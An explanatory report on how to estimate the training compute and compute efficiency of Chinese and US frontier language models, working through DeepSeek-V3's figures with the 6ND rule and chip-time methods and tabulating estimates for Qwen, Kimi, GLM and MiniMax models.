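# Estimating the compute efficiency of Chinese and US frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

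## What training compute and compute efficiency mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets for each of those operations. People began to argue publicly about both after late 2024, when Chinese companies started releasing language models that came close to the best American ones, apparently with much less hardware. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, although DeepSeek probably had far less compute. OpenAI and Google publish few of the numbers needed to confirm this, so outsiders have to estimate them.

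### Training a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called parameters, or weights. These start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. The model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this process on more text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly training such a predictor on a very large body of data and then harnessing what it has learned.

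DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company adjusted the model's parameters after each batch of at most 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least about 350,000 adjustments.

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total grows with the number of parameters used on each token and the number of training tokens. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European Commission favours this measure partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The totals are large enough that people write them as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times 10²⁴ FLOP.

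Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic or human judge rewards good attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during reinforcement learning. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

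For V4, DeepSeek put copies of the base model through both steps separately for mathematics, coding and other fields. It then trained a single model to imitate these specialists. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, though people now use the word loosely. Here, the specialists were all DeepSeek's own models.

Whether a compute figure includes post-training can matter a good deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the raw model predicts text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Kaplan's data as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A count of pre-training compute alone would leave out whatever compute produced that ten-point gain.

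### Mixture-of-experts models

In the older "dense" design, a model uses every parameter to process every token. Most Chinese flagship models since late 2024 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters are all the numbers it has learned, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for one token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, about 3% of the total.

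The model is a stack of 61 layers, and each token passes through all of them. Every layer holds 384 experts that compete for tokens and one shared expert that processes everything. In most layers a small routing network scores the 384 for the token at hand and sends it to six. The layer dimensions that DeepSeek publishes imply about 66 million parameters per expert, hence some 1.55 trillion in all the experts together. Seven experts in each of 61 layers make about 28 billion. The other 21 billion or so active parameters must therefore sit in the parts that every token uses, chiefly the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. (These splits are inferred; the two headline sizes are disclosed.)

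Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, because an expert performs no operations on tokens that aren't routed to it. Treating V4-Pro as a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 33. The total parameter count still matters for memory, because the machines have to store every expert whether or not a token uses it.

### Why more compute has usually bought more capability

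A larger model has room for more patterns, and more text supplies more patterns to learn. Both cost FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* sums up the record: training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. (Epoch AI is a research group that keeps the largest public database of AI models, and many outside estimates of training compute come from it.)

DeepSeek's own tests show the pattern and its limits. The company ran three of its base models, before any post-training, on the same benchmarks (standard tests with known answers).

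| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |

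DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, nearly as many as V4-Pro, and in much the same way. Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives V4-Pro roughly four times the pre-training compute of V4-Flash. V4-Pro did far better on factual recall, moderately better in mathematics and barely better on BIG-Bench Hard. More compute usually goes with better results, as it did here, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute. V4-Pro also has more than five times the total parameters, and some of the gain in recall may come from the extra room to store facts.

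V4-Flash uses about a third as many active parameters per token as V3.2 but scores higher on most of DeepSeek's tests, though not on MATH. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods. Researchers call this kind of improvement algorithmic progress, meaning that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls over time.

Nobody knows precisely how fast that fall is. An earlier estimate put it at about threefold a year for pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute in California, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models of 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. Even the low figure complicates comparisons between countries, because a model released six months after its rival should need less compute to reach the same capability, whoever built it. An analyst who ignores release dates will credit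 the later developer's skill for that difference.

### Four things called efficiency

DeepSeek advertises V4 as "highly efficient" because V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 when working with a million tokens of context. That figure describes the compute needed to run the model, not to train it. Brookings discusses both designs that save compute and number formats that halve memory use as forms of efficiency. These savings are real, but none of them measures how much capability a developer got from a given amount of training compute.

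Compute efficiency in the strict sense is capability per training FLOP. To compare two developers, an analyst fixes a level of capability and compares how much training compute each needed to reach it. If one needed three times as much as the other, the efficiency ratio is 3.

Utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Chips lose the rest waiting for data or for each other. Higher utilisation shortens a training run but does not change the number of operations the model needs.

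The dollar cost of a training run depends on the number of operations, the chips' utilisation and the price of a GPU hour (one AI chip running for one hour). It also depends on which expenses are counted. DeepSeek's low figure for V3, which unsettled stock markets in January 2025, was a dollar cost that left out some expenses.

Customers notice the price per answer, which depends on the model's active parameters, the length of the answer, the serving hardware and the seller's profit margin. The seller can also set the price below cost.

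An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose models A and B score the same on every test. Both developers rent chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at $2 an hour.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Utilisation | 20% | 50% |
| GPU hours | 6.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Cost of the run | $13.9 million | $11.1 million |
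| Price per million tokens | $1 | $3 |
| Tokens per answer | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Price per answer | 1 cent | 0.6 cents |

A is twice as compute-efficient, since B's developer used twice as many FLOP to reach the same capability. But A cost more to train because its chips ran at only a fifth of their full speed. A also costs more per answer, despite its lower price per token, because it generates five times as many tokens. A reader who saw only the training cost and the cost per answer would wrongly conclude that B was more compute-efficient.

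### The developers

Five Chinese developers supply most of the evidence. DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, makes the V3 and V4 models and the reasoning model R1, and describes its methods in long technical reports. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, makes GLM. MiniMax sells models under its own name.

Most of their leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and count them. This may not last. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Alibaba as having recently leaned towards closed releases.

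In the US, OpenAI makes the GPT models and released o1, the first reasoning model. Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. Meta, which makes the Llama series, was for years the main American publisher of open-weight models. The top models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning customers can use them but can't inspect them.

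Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's figures. That total includes serving customers, so it is a poor guide to any one model. Most development spending also goes to things other than the final training run, which is the run or runs that directly produce a released model. Research compute includes final training runs as well as experiments, synthetic data generation and models that are never released. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

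### The question, and how anyone would know

Do Chinese models reach a given capability with less training compute than American ones?

Estimates of compute efficiency matter to regulators because some of them use training compute as a proxy for capability. According to the law firm Freshfields, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act unless shown otherwise. A developer who can match that model's capability with a third of the compute may stay under the threshold. The estimates also matter to forecasters. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress as a function of training compute and algorithms, so an error about one distorts the estimate of the other.

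Estimating compute efficiency requires a capability measure and a training compute figure for each model. Analysts often measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits statistically to scores on many benchmarks. The ECI can also be used to measure the capability lag, which is how long ago the leading US model reached the best Chinese model's current level. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind on reasoning. A short lag could reflect high compute efficiency or a large amount of training compute.

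The compute figures vary in quality. An estimate is disclosed if the developer published the inputs, inferred if outsiders deduced them, and bounded if only a limit is known. Comparing estimates of different kinds can mislead, as Epoch AI's figures for two early reasoning models show. Epoch estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1, and DeepSeek had published the size and token count of R1's base model. Epoch's figure for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a "speculative guesstimate" that assumes o1 started from GPT-4o and that post-training added little. These figures don't establish that DeepSeek needed only a tenth of the compute, because the o1 figure is a guess and R1 was close to o1 only on some benchmarks.

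Training compute is no easier to estimate for newer American models. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶. The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026), citing a colleague's clarification, noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that this bound includes post-training. Both statements could be true, since "most" leaves room for a few much larger models. For a particular Claude model, choosing one figure over the other changes the compute estimate by at least a factor of ten, and the efficiency ratio changes by the same factor.

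## Two ways to calculate the compute of a training run

An outsider can calculate the number of operations needed to train a model of a given size on a given amount of text, or multiply the hours the chips ran by the speed at which they worked. The European Commission's AI Act guidelines (2025) cover both methods in an annex. According to PPC Land, a developer may use either as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

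DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good model for trying both methods because DeepSeek disclosed the model's size, training tokens and GPU hours. A few months later, it also disclosed the speed of the chips.

### Counting operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. In the forward pass, when the model turns text into a prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

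In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. It calculates how the prediction error depends on this parameter, which takes one multiplication and one addition. It also calculates how the error depends on the incoming number, so that it can adjust the parameters in the layer below, where that number came from. This takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP and the two passes together take 6.

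With N parameters in use and D training tokens, training compute C is

C = 6ND

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* compares the passes layer by layer and finds that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The first layer is an exception because there is no layer below it. Updating the parameters also takes compute, but it happens only once per batch. A V3 batch held about 63 million tokens (inferred from DeepSeek's throughput figures), so a few extra operations per parameter per batch add very little to the total.

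The rule is easy to misapply. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, and some authors count the pair as one operation, which halves the total. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, so if a developer trains on the same 5 trillion tokens three times, D is 15 trillion.

Small models need a further correction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for its model database, works through the 2017 translation model that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That model had about 210 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while counting layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The gap comes from the embedding tables, which hold 62 million parameters and turn each token into a list of numbers by lookup, without arithmetic. In V3 the input table holds only about 2.5%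 of the active parameters (inferred), so it barely affects the result.

### Why N means active parameters

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek disclosed both figures, and anyone can check them against the public weights. Each routed expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million parameters in total. Training an expert on one token takes about 6 × 44 million = 264 million FLOP, and experts that don't process the token add no compute.

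Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calculates that the routed experts hold 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters, and each token goes to only 8 of the 256 in a layer. N is therefore 37 billion:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is V3's pre-training compute, calculated entirely from disclosed inputs. Using total parameters instead of active ones would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. That mistake would also put V3 far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when it is well below.

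### Checking the rule against DeepSeek's own count

The rule implies 222 billion FLOP per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives about 250 billion for texts of 4,096 tokens. That figure needs a check, even though it comes from DeepSeek's own staff, because the same comparison gives 394 billion for Qwen-72B, a dense model. This is hard to explain, since six times 72 billion is already 432 billion.

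The paper's data on training speed allow a check of the 250 billion FLOP per token figure. V3 trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day using 2,048 chips, each performing 385 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying that speed by the number of chips and the seconds in a day, then dividing by the daily tokens, gives 249.7 billion FLOP per token. This shows that the figure is consistent with the paper's other data, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because DeepSeek derived the speed from a count of operations.

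The data also show that the extra operations come from attention. Zhao and colleagues report a second, higher speed of 432 trillion FLOP per second for the same run, calculated the same way except for attention. The model relates each token only to earlier ones, so it uses half of all possible pairs. The lower speed includes only that half, while the higher speed includes every pair.

Repeating the division with 432 trillion gives 280 billion FLOP per token, so half of the pairs must take about 30 billion FLOP. Subtracting that from 250 billion leaves 219 billion, or 6 × 36.5 billion. Since 36.5 billion is close to V3's active parameter count without the input embedding table, DeepSeek's figure is the 6ND rule plus attention.

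Including attention brings V3's pre-training compute to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13% more than the simple rule gives. Counting every pair of tokens would raise it to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These differences don't matter for most purposes, provided the analyst uses the same method for both models in a comparison.

### What else the rule leaves out

The 13% holds only for texts of about 4,000 tokens. Attention relates each token to the earlier ones, so its compute per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the compute for the parameters stays the same. For V3, the two would be equal at about 29,000 tokens (inferred). At 128,000 tokens, attention would take more than four times as much compute as the parameters, and 6ND would leave out most of the total.

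Newer designs change this correction. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of attention that first compress the record of earlier tokens. One then selects only part of the compressed record, while the other compresses more heavily but uses all of it. Applying V3's attention compute to V4 would overstate the compute needed for long texts, perhaps by a lot.

V3 also has a multi-token prediction module, which learns to predict a token beyond the next one. The module has a single layer and reuses the large output layer, adding roughly 4% to the operations per token (inferred). DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion operations per token appears to exclude the module, since the parameters and attention already account for the whole figure. V4 keeps the same module.

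Recomputation can matter more. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Recomputing everything would mean a second forward pass, which raises the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. By convention, analysts leave these repeated operations out of both training compute and utilisation. Counting every operation the chips executed could give a figure up to a third higher.

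Training stages after pre-training need their own calculation. For V3, these stages took only 124,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for the full training, and most of those hours went to adapting the model to longer texts. If the GPUs ran at the same speed as in pre-training, these stages would add about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or less than 5%, to the pre-training compute.

Reinforcement learning breaks the rule in a different way, because the model has to write its own training text. Epoch AI estimated the compute for R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to V3:

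1. The training ran for about 8,000 steps. In each step the model wrote, on Epoch's assumptions, 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions, averaging about 4,000 tokens. That makes some 2.1 trillion tokens.
2. Writing a token normally costs 2 FLOP per active parameter. V3's attention needs unusually much arithmetic during writing, which roughly doubles this to 4.
3. Learning from the token in the backward pass costs another 4.
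4. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the total is about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is less than a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. Unlike the V3 figure, it is an inferred estimate, because DeepSeek had not published the number of questions per step or answers per question. Epoch took both numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project and noted that 512 questions per step was also plausible, which would halve the result. The factor of 8 may also be a little low, because many training systems run the generated answers through the model again before the backward pass, which would add about 2 FLOP per parameter.

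### Counting chip time

The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = GPU hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Data sheets often also list a speed twice as high, which chips reach only if many of the parameters are zero. Analysts shouldn't use that figure for training.

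For V3, the calculation can be reversed to find utilisation from the operation count. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. DeepSeek used NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. The H800's peak for 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the chips ran at about 35% of peak.

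DeepSeek published 38.9%. Almost all of the difference comes from attention. Using 250 billion FLOP per token instead of 222 billion, the calculation gives 39.0%. DeepSeek also published 43.7%, which counts attention between every pair of tokens. All three percentages are for the same work, done on the same chips in the same amount of time.

DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly its total of 2.664 million GPU hours. The total therefore seems to have been calculated from that rate rather than taken from a log of how long the cluster was busy. If so, it would leave out time lost to crashes and restarts, which would make the run longer and more expensive but would not add to the model's training compute.

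Some of the lost speed is easy to trace. A V3 training step took 19.9 seconds, according to Zhao and colleagues. Chips sat idle for 2.1 of those seconds while waiting for results from other chips, and updating the parameters took another 0.3 seconds. Moving data between chips slowed training more. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor cores for communication. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of communication because a token's experts are usually on different chips.

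### Why number formats make this ambiguous

Computers can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. An H800 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, with a peak of 19.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit. In its trials on smaller models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

Against the 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation by the 6ND count falls from 35% to about 17%.

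| Operations counted | FLOP per token | Pre-training compute | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only (6ND) | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| Parameters, plus attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 19% |
| Parameters, plus attention between all pairs | 280 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 22% |

The right peak for V3 lies between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that developers convert only part of the model to 8 bits, so they gain less than a factor of two in speed. If a fifth of the operations ran in 16-bit and the rest in 8-bit, the fastest possible speed would be about 16.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and V3 would have reached 23% of it. DeepSeek used the 16-bit peak for its published figures, which makes them easy to compare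 with those for older models but overstates how fully the chips were used.

The 8-bit peak is also harder to approach in practice. The H800 adds up 8-bit products with limited precision, so DeepSeek had to repeatedly move partial results to another part of the chip for rescaling. Zhao and colleagues list these transfers among the hardware's limitations because the transfers reduce efficiency.

If an outsider knows only the GPU hours, their estimate can double depending on which peak speed they use for the chip. At 35% utilization, V3's GPU hours give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 6.6 × 10²⁴ with the 8-bit peak. The 35% looks equally reasonable in both cases, but only the first estimate is close to the actual compute.

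Counting operations avoids this problem because 6ND doesn't depend on the number format. Epoch AI's database treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal. Under that convention, training in 8-bit makes operations cheaper without reducing their number, so it doesn't improve compute efficiency in the strict sense. DeepSeek, however, measured the reduction in compute needed to run V4 in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which weights operations by number format (FP8 is the 8-bit format). Such figures aren't directly comparable with plain counts.

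V4 stores its routed experts in 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, current chips multiply these by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, but future chips could be a third more efficient at it. If they are, an analyst will need to know which chip was used as well as the number format.

### What utilisation to assume

Most developers don't publish their utilisation, so outsiders have to assume a value. Epoch AI puts typical values for large training runs at 30% to 50%. Its analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning on the H800. Denain and Wu use a lower range because the H800 has the H100's peak speed but, they write, worse memory and slower links. They treat the two ends of the range as the 10th and 90th percentiles, so they expect about one run in five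 to fall outside it.

As a test, the table applies that range to V3's 2.664 million GPU hours, using three peak speeds that an analyst might plausibly choose. The operation count, including attention, is 3.7 × 10²⁴.

| Peak speed assumed (FLOP per second) | Compute at 15% | Compute at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit: 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit, slower PCIe card: 15.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
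| 8-bit, faster SXM card: 19.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

The right answer lies just above the range calculated with the 16-bit peak and inside the range calculated with either 8-bit peak, though the range is too wide to be of much use. Denain and Wu use the 16-bit peak unless a developer states that it trained in 8-bit, in which case they use 15.1 × 10¹⁴. That appears to be a mistake, because their 16-bit peak is for the SXM version of the H800, which plugs into a server's main board, while their 8-bit peak is for the slower PCIe version, an expansion card. DeepSeek says it used the SXM version. The apparent mistake affects only one model in their sample.

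DeepSeek may also have got more speed out of its chips when training V3 than is typical, since it put unusual effort into doing so. A Chinese developer with the same hardware and less specialised software could well fall near the bottom of the range.

Utilisation is much lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, and much less certain. A model writes answers one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them. In pre-training, the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them on thousands of tokens. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix that describes their simulation. They can't have used both ranges. A million H800 hours comes to 3.6 × 10²² FLOP at 1% of the 16-bit peak and 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP at 20%.

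Epoch AI seems to have changed its view of utilisation during reinforcement learning. Early in 2025, it calculated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have taken as many GPU hours as V3's pre-training only if utilisation had been around 5%, which it considered unrealistic. A year later, one of Denain and Wu's ranges started at 5% and the other had 5% near its middle. If the newer figures are right, reinforcement learning can use a large share of a developer's GPU hours while contributing a small share of the FLOP. In that case, GPU hours are a poor guide to training compute unless the developer reports them separately for each stage.

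Utilisation also changes quickly as software improves. NVIDIA has used V3's design to test its newer chips, and reached 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip on the GB300, about four times what DeepSeek got from the H800. In six months, better software had raised the speed 1.5 times on the same hardware, and nearly tenfold with JAX, a different software framework. An analyst who knew the model, the chip and the GPU hours, but not the developer's software version, could still misjudge the compute by a large factor.

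One way to narrow the guess is to model the run itself. *DeepSeek-V3*, a series of worked performance analyses by ezyang, starts with the fastest run the hardware could theoretically allow and adds real-world delays one by one, to predict without access to a cluster what a recording of the actual run would look like. This takes far more work than picking a number between 30% and 50%, and it requires a detailed description of the model, which only open-weight developers provide.

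### How large the errors are

When a developer discloses active parameters and tokens, counting operations is accurate to within perhaps 10% or 20% for pre-training on texts of ordinary length. The simple estimate for V3 is 11% below the fuller count, well within the EU's 30% margin. For open-weight models, the main uncertainty is the number of tokens, because nobody outside the company can count the training text. Since C is proportional to D, guessing the number of tokens wrong by a factor of two makes the compute estimate wrong by the same factor.

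Estimates from chip time are rougher. Even with exact GPU hours, assuming utilisation of 30% to 50% makes the highest estimate 1.7 times the lowest. An unknown number format can add a larger error. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for one week on a single chip. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and those unknowns alone could change the estimate fourfold. A developer calculating its own compute avoids these problems because it can measure its chips' speed directly. Developers can therefore realistically meet the EU's margin, but outsiders who have only GPU hours often can't.

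For these reasons Epoch AI counts operations whenever it can. It also grades its estimates by how much it had to assume:

- "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten. A missing utilisation figure alone doesn't cost an estimate this grade.
- "Likely" estimates should be within a factor of 10. MedBERT's missing number format puts it here.
- "Speculative" estimates should be within a factor of 31. These rest on guesses about basic matters such as the hardware and the length of the run.

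The "confident" range seems wide for a model as well documented as V3. Epoch AI had earlier applied both methods to a few models, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Those models were also well documented, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of how closely the methods agree when an analyst has to guess the inputs.

### What a disagreement can reveal

Using both methods on the same model can expose a wrong input, because together they imply a speed for each chip, which has to be physically possible and reasonably normal. For example, mistakenly using V3's total parameters gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To perform that many operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have had to run at 62 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, three times the H800's 8-bit peak. An analyst who didn't know that V3 was a mixture-of-experts model could tell from this alone that N was too large.

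In early 2025, before DeepSeek had described its hardware in detail, Epoch AI wrongly assumed that V3's chips were PCIe cards with an 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion FLOP per second. This gave a utilisation of 23%, which Epoch called unspectacular, adding that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive. The published figures show that the chips were the SXM version, since 385 trillion FLOP per second is 38.9% of that version's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. The same speed would have been 51% of the PCIe card's 16-bit peak, slightly above the typical range for utilisation.

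With the correct card, utilisation was 17% of the 8-bit peak, even lower than Epoch thought. Assuming the wrong card did not affect Epoch's estimate of V3's training compute, because Epoch counted operations. If Epoch had used GPU hours instead, the mistake would have made its estimate about a quarter too low.

The comparison also helps with the suspicion, common in early 2025, that DeepSeek had understated how much hardware V3 needed. It shows that the reported hours were enough for the job, with the chips running at an ordinary speed for a well-optimised run. If DeepSeek had reported only a fifth as many hours, the chips would have had to run at 97% of their 8-bit peak, which would not have been credible. But the comparison can't rule out a moderate understatement, because more hours would mean that the chips ran more slowly than 385 trillion FLOP per second and that utilisation was lower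 than DeepSeek says. At twice the reported hours, utilisation would have been 19% of the 16-bit peak, which is still within Denain and Wu's range for the H800.

Comparing the two methods doesn't reveal errors that affect both equally. If DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the hours in its reports, the implied speed would be the same, but the actual training compute would be twice the accepted figure. Nothing in the published figures suggests that DeepSeek did this. But the token count and the GPU hours both come from DeepSeek, and the model's size is the only main input that outsiders can check.

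## Estimates for the five Chinese developers, and what they leave undisclosed

Outsiders need a model's active parameter count and number of training tokens to estimate its training compute with the 6ND rule. From 2023 to early 2026, the five Chinese developers published both figures for most of their main models, so their training compute is much easier to estimate than that of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their disclosures have since become less complete, and the biggest gap is for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest of the models.

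The table lists the rule's estimates for each developer's main models. They all cover pre-training only and leave out attention, which added 13% to the count for DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Nov 2023 | 67 billion (dense) | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10²³ | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
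| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| Qwen-72B | Nov 2023 | 72 billion (dense) | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 72.7 billion (dense) | 7 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
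| Qwen2.5-72B | Sept 2024 | 72.7 billion (dense) | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| Qwen3-Max | Sept 2025 | Not published | 36 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ | Bounded |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 32 billion | 15.5 + about 15 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
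| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | Not published | 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ | Bounded |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| MiniMax-01 | Jan 2025 | 45.9 billion | About 11.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Inferred |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 45.9 billion | About 11.4 + 7.5 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | Inferred |
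| MiniMax-M2 | Oct 2025 | 10 billion | Not published | 0.9 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Bounded |

The MiniMax-01 figure is inferred because its token total is the sum of three training phases of 7.2, 3.2 and 1 trillion tokens. K2.5 and M1 were each trained further from an earlier base model, so their rows add the new tokens to the old ones. The ranges marked "bounded" are plausible limits based on scenarios, and the true figures could lie outside them.

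### More tokens, fewer active parameters

In late 2023 DeepSeek and Alibaba trained their largest open models on 2 or 3 trillion tokens. By 2026 a typical flagship was trained on around 30 trillion. Training compute grew more slowly because the developers also moved from dense models to mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-235B used twice as many training tokens as Qwen2.5-72B but about 40% less compute. V4-Flash used more than twice as many tokens as V3, also with less compute.

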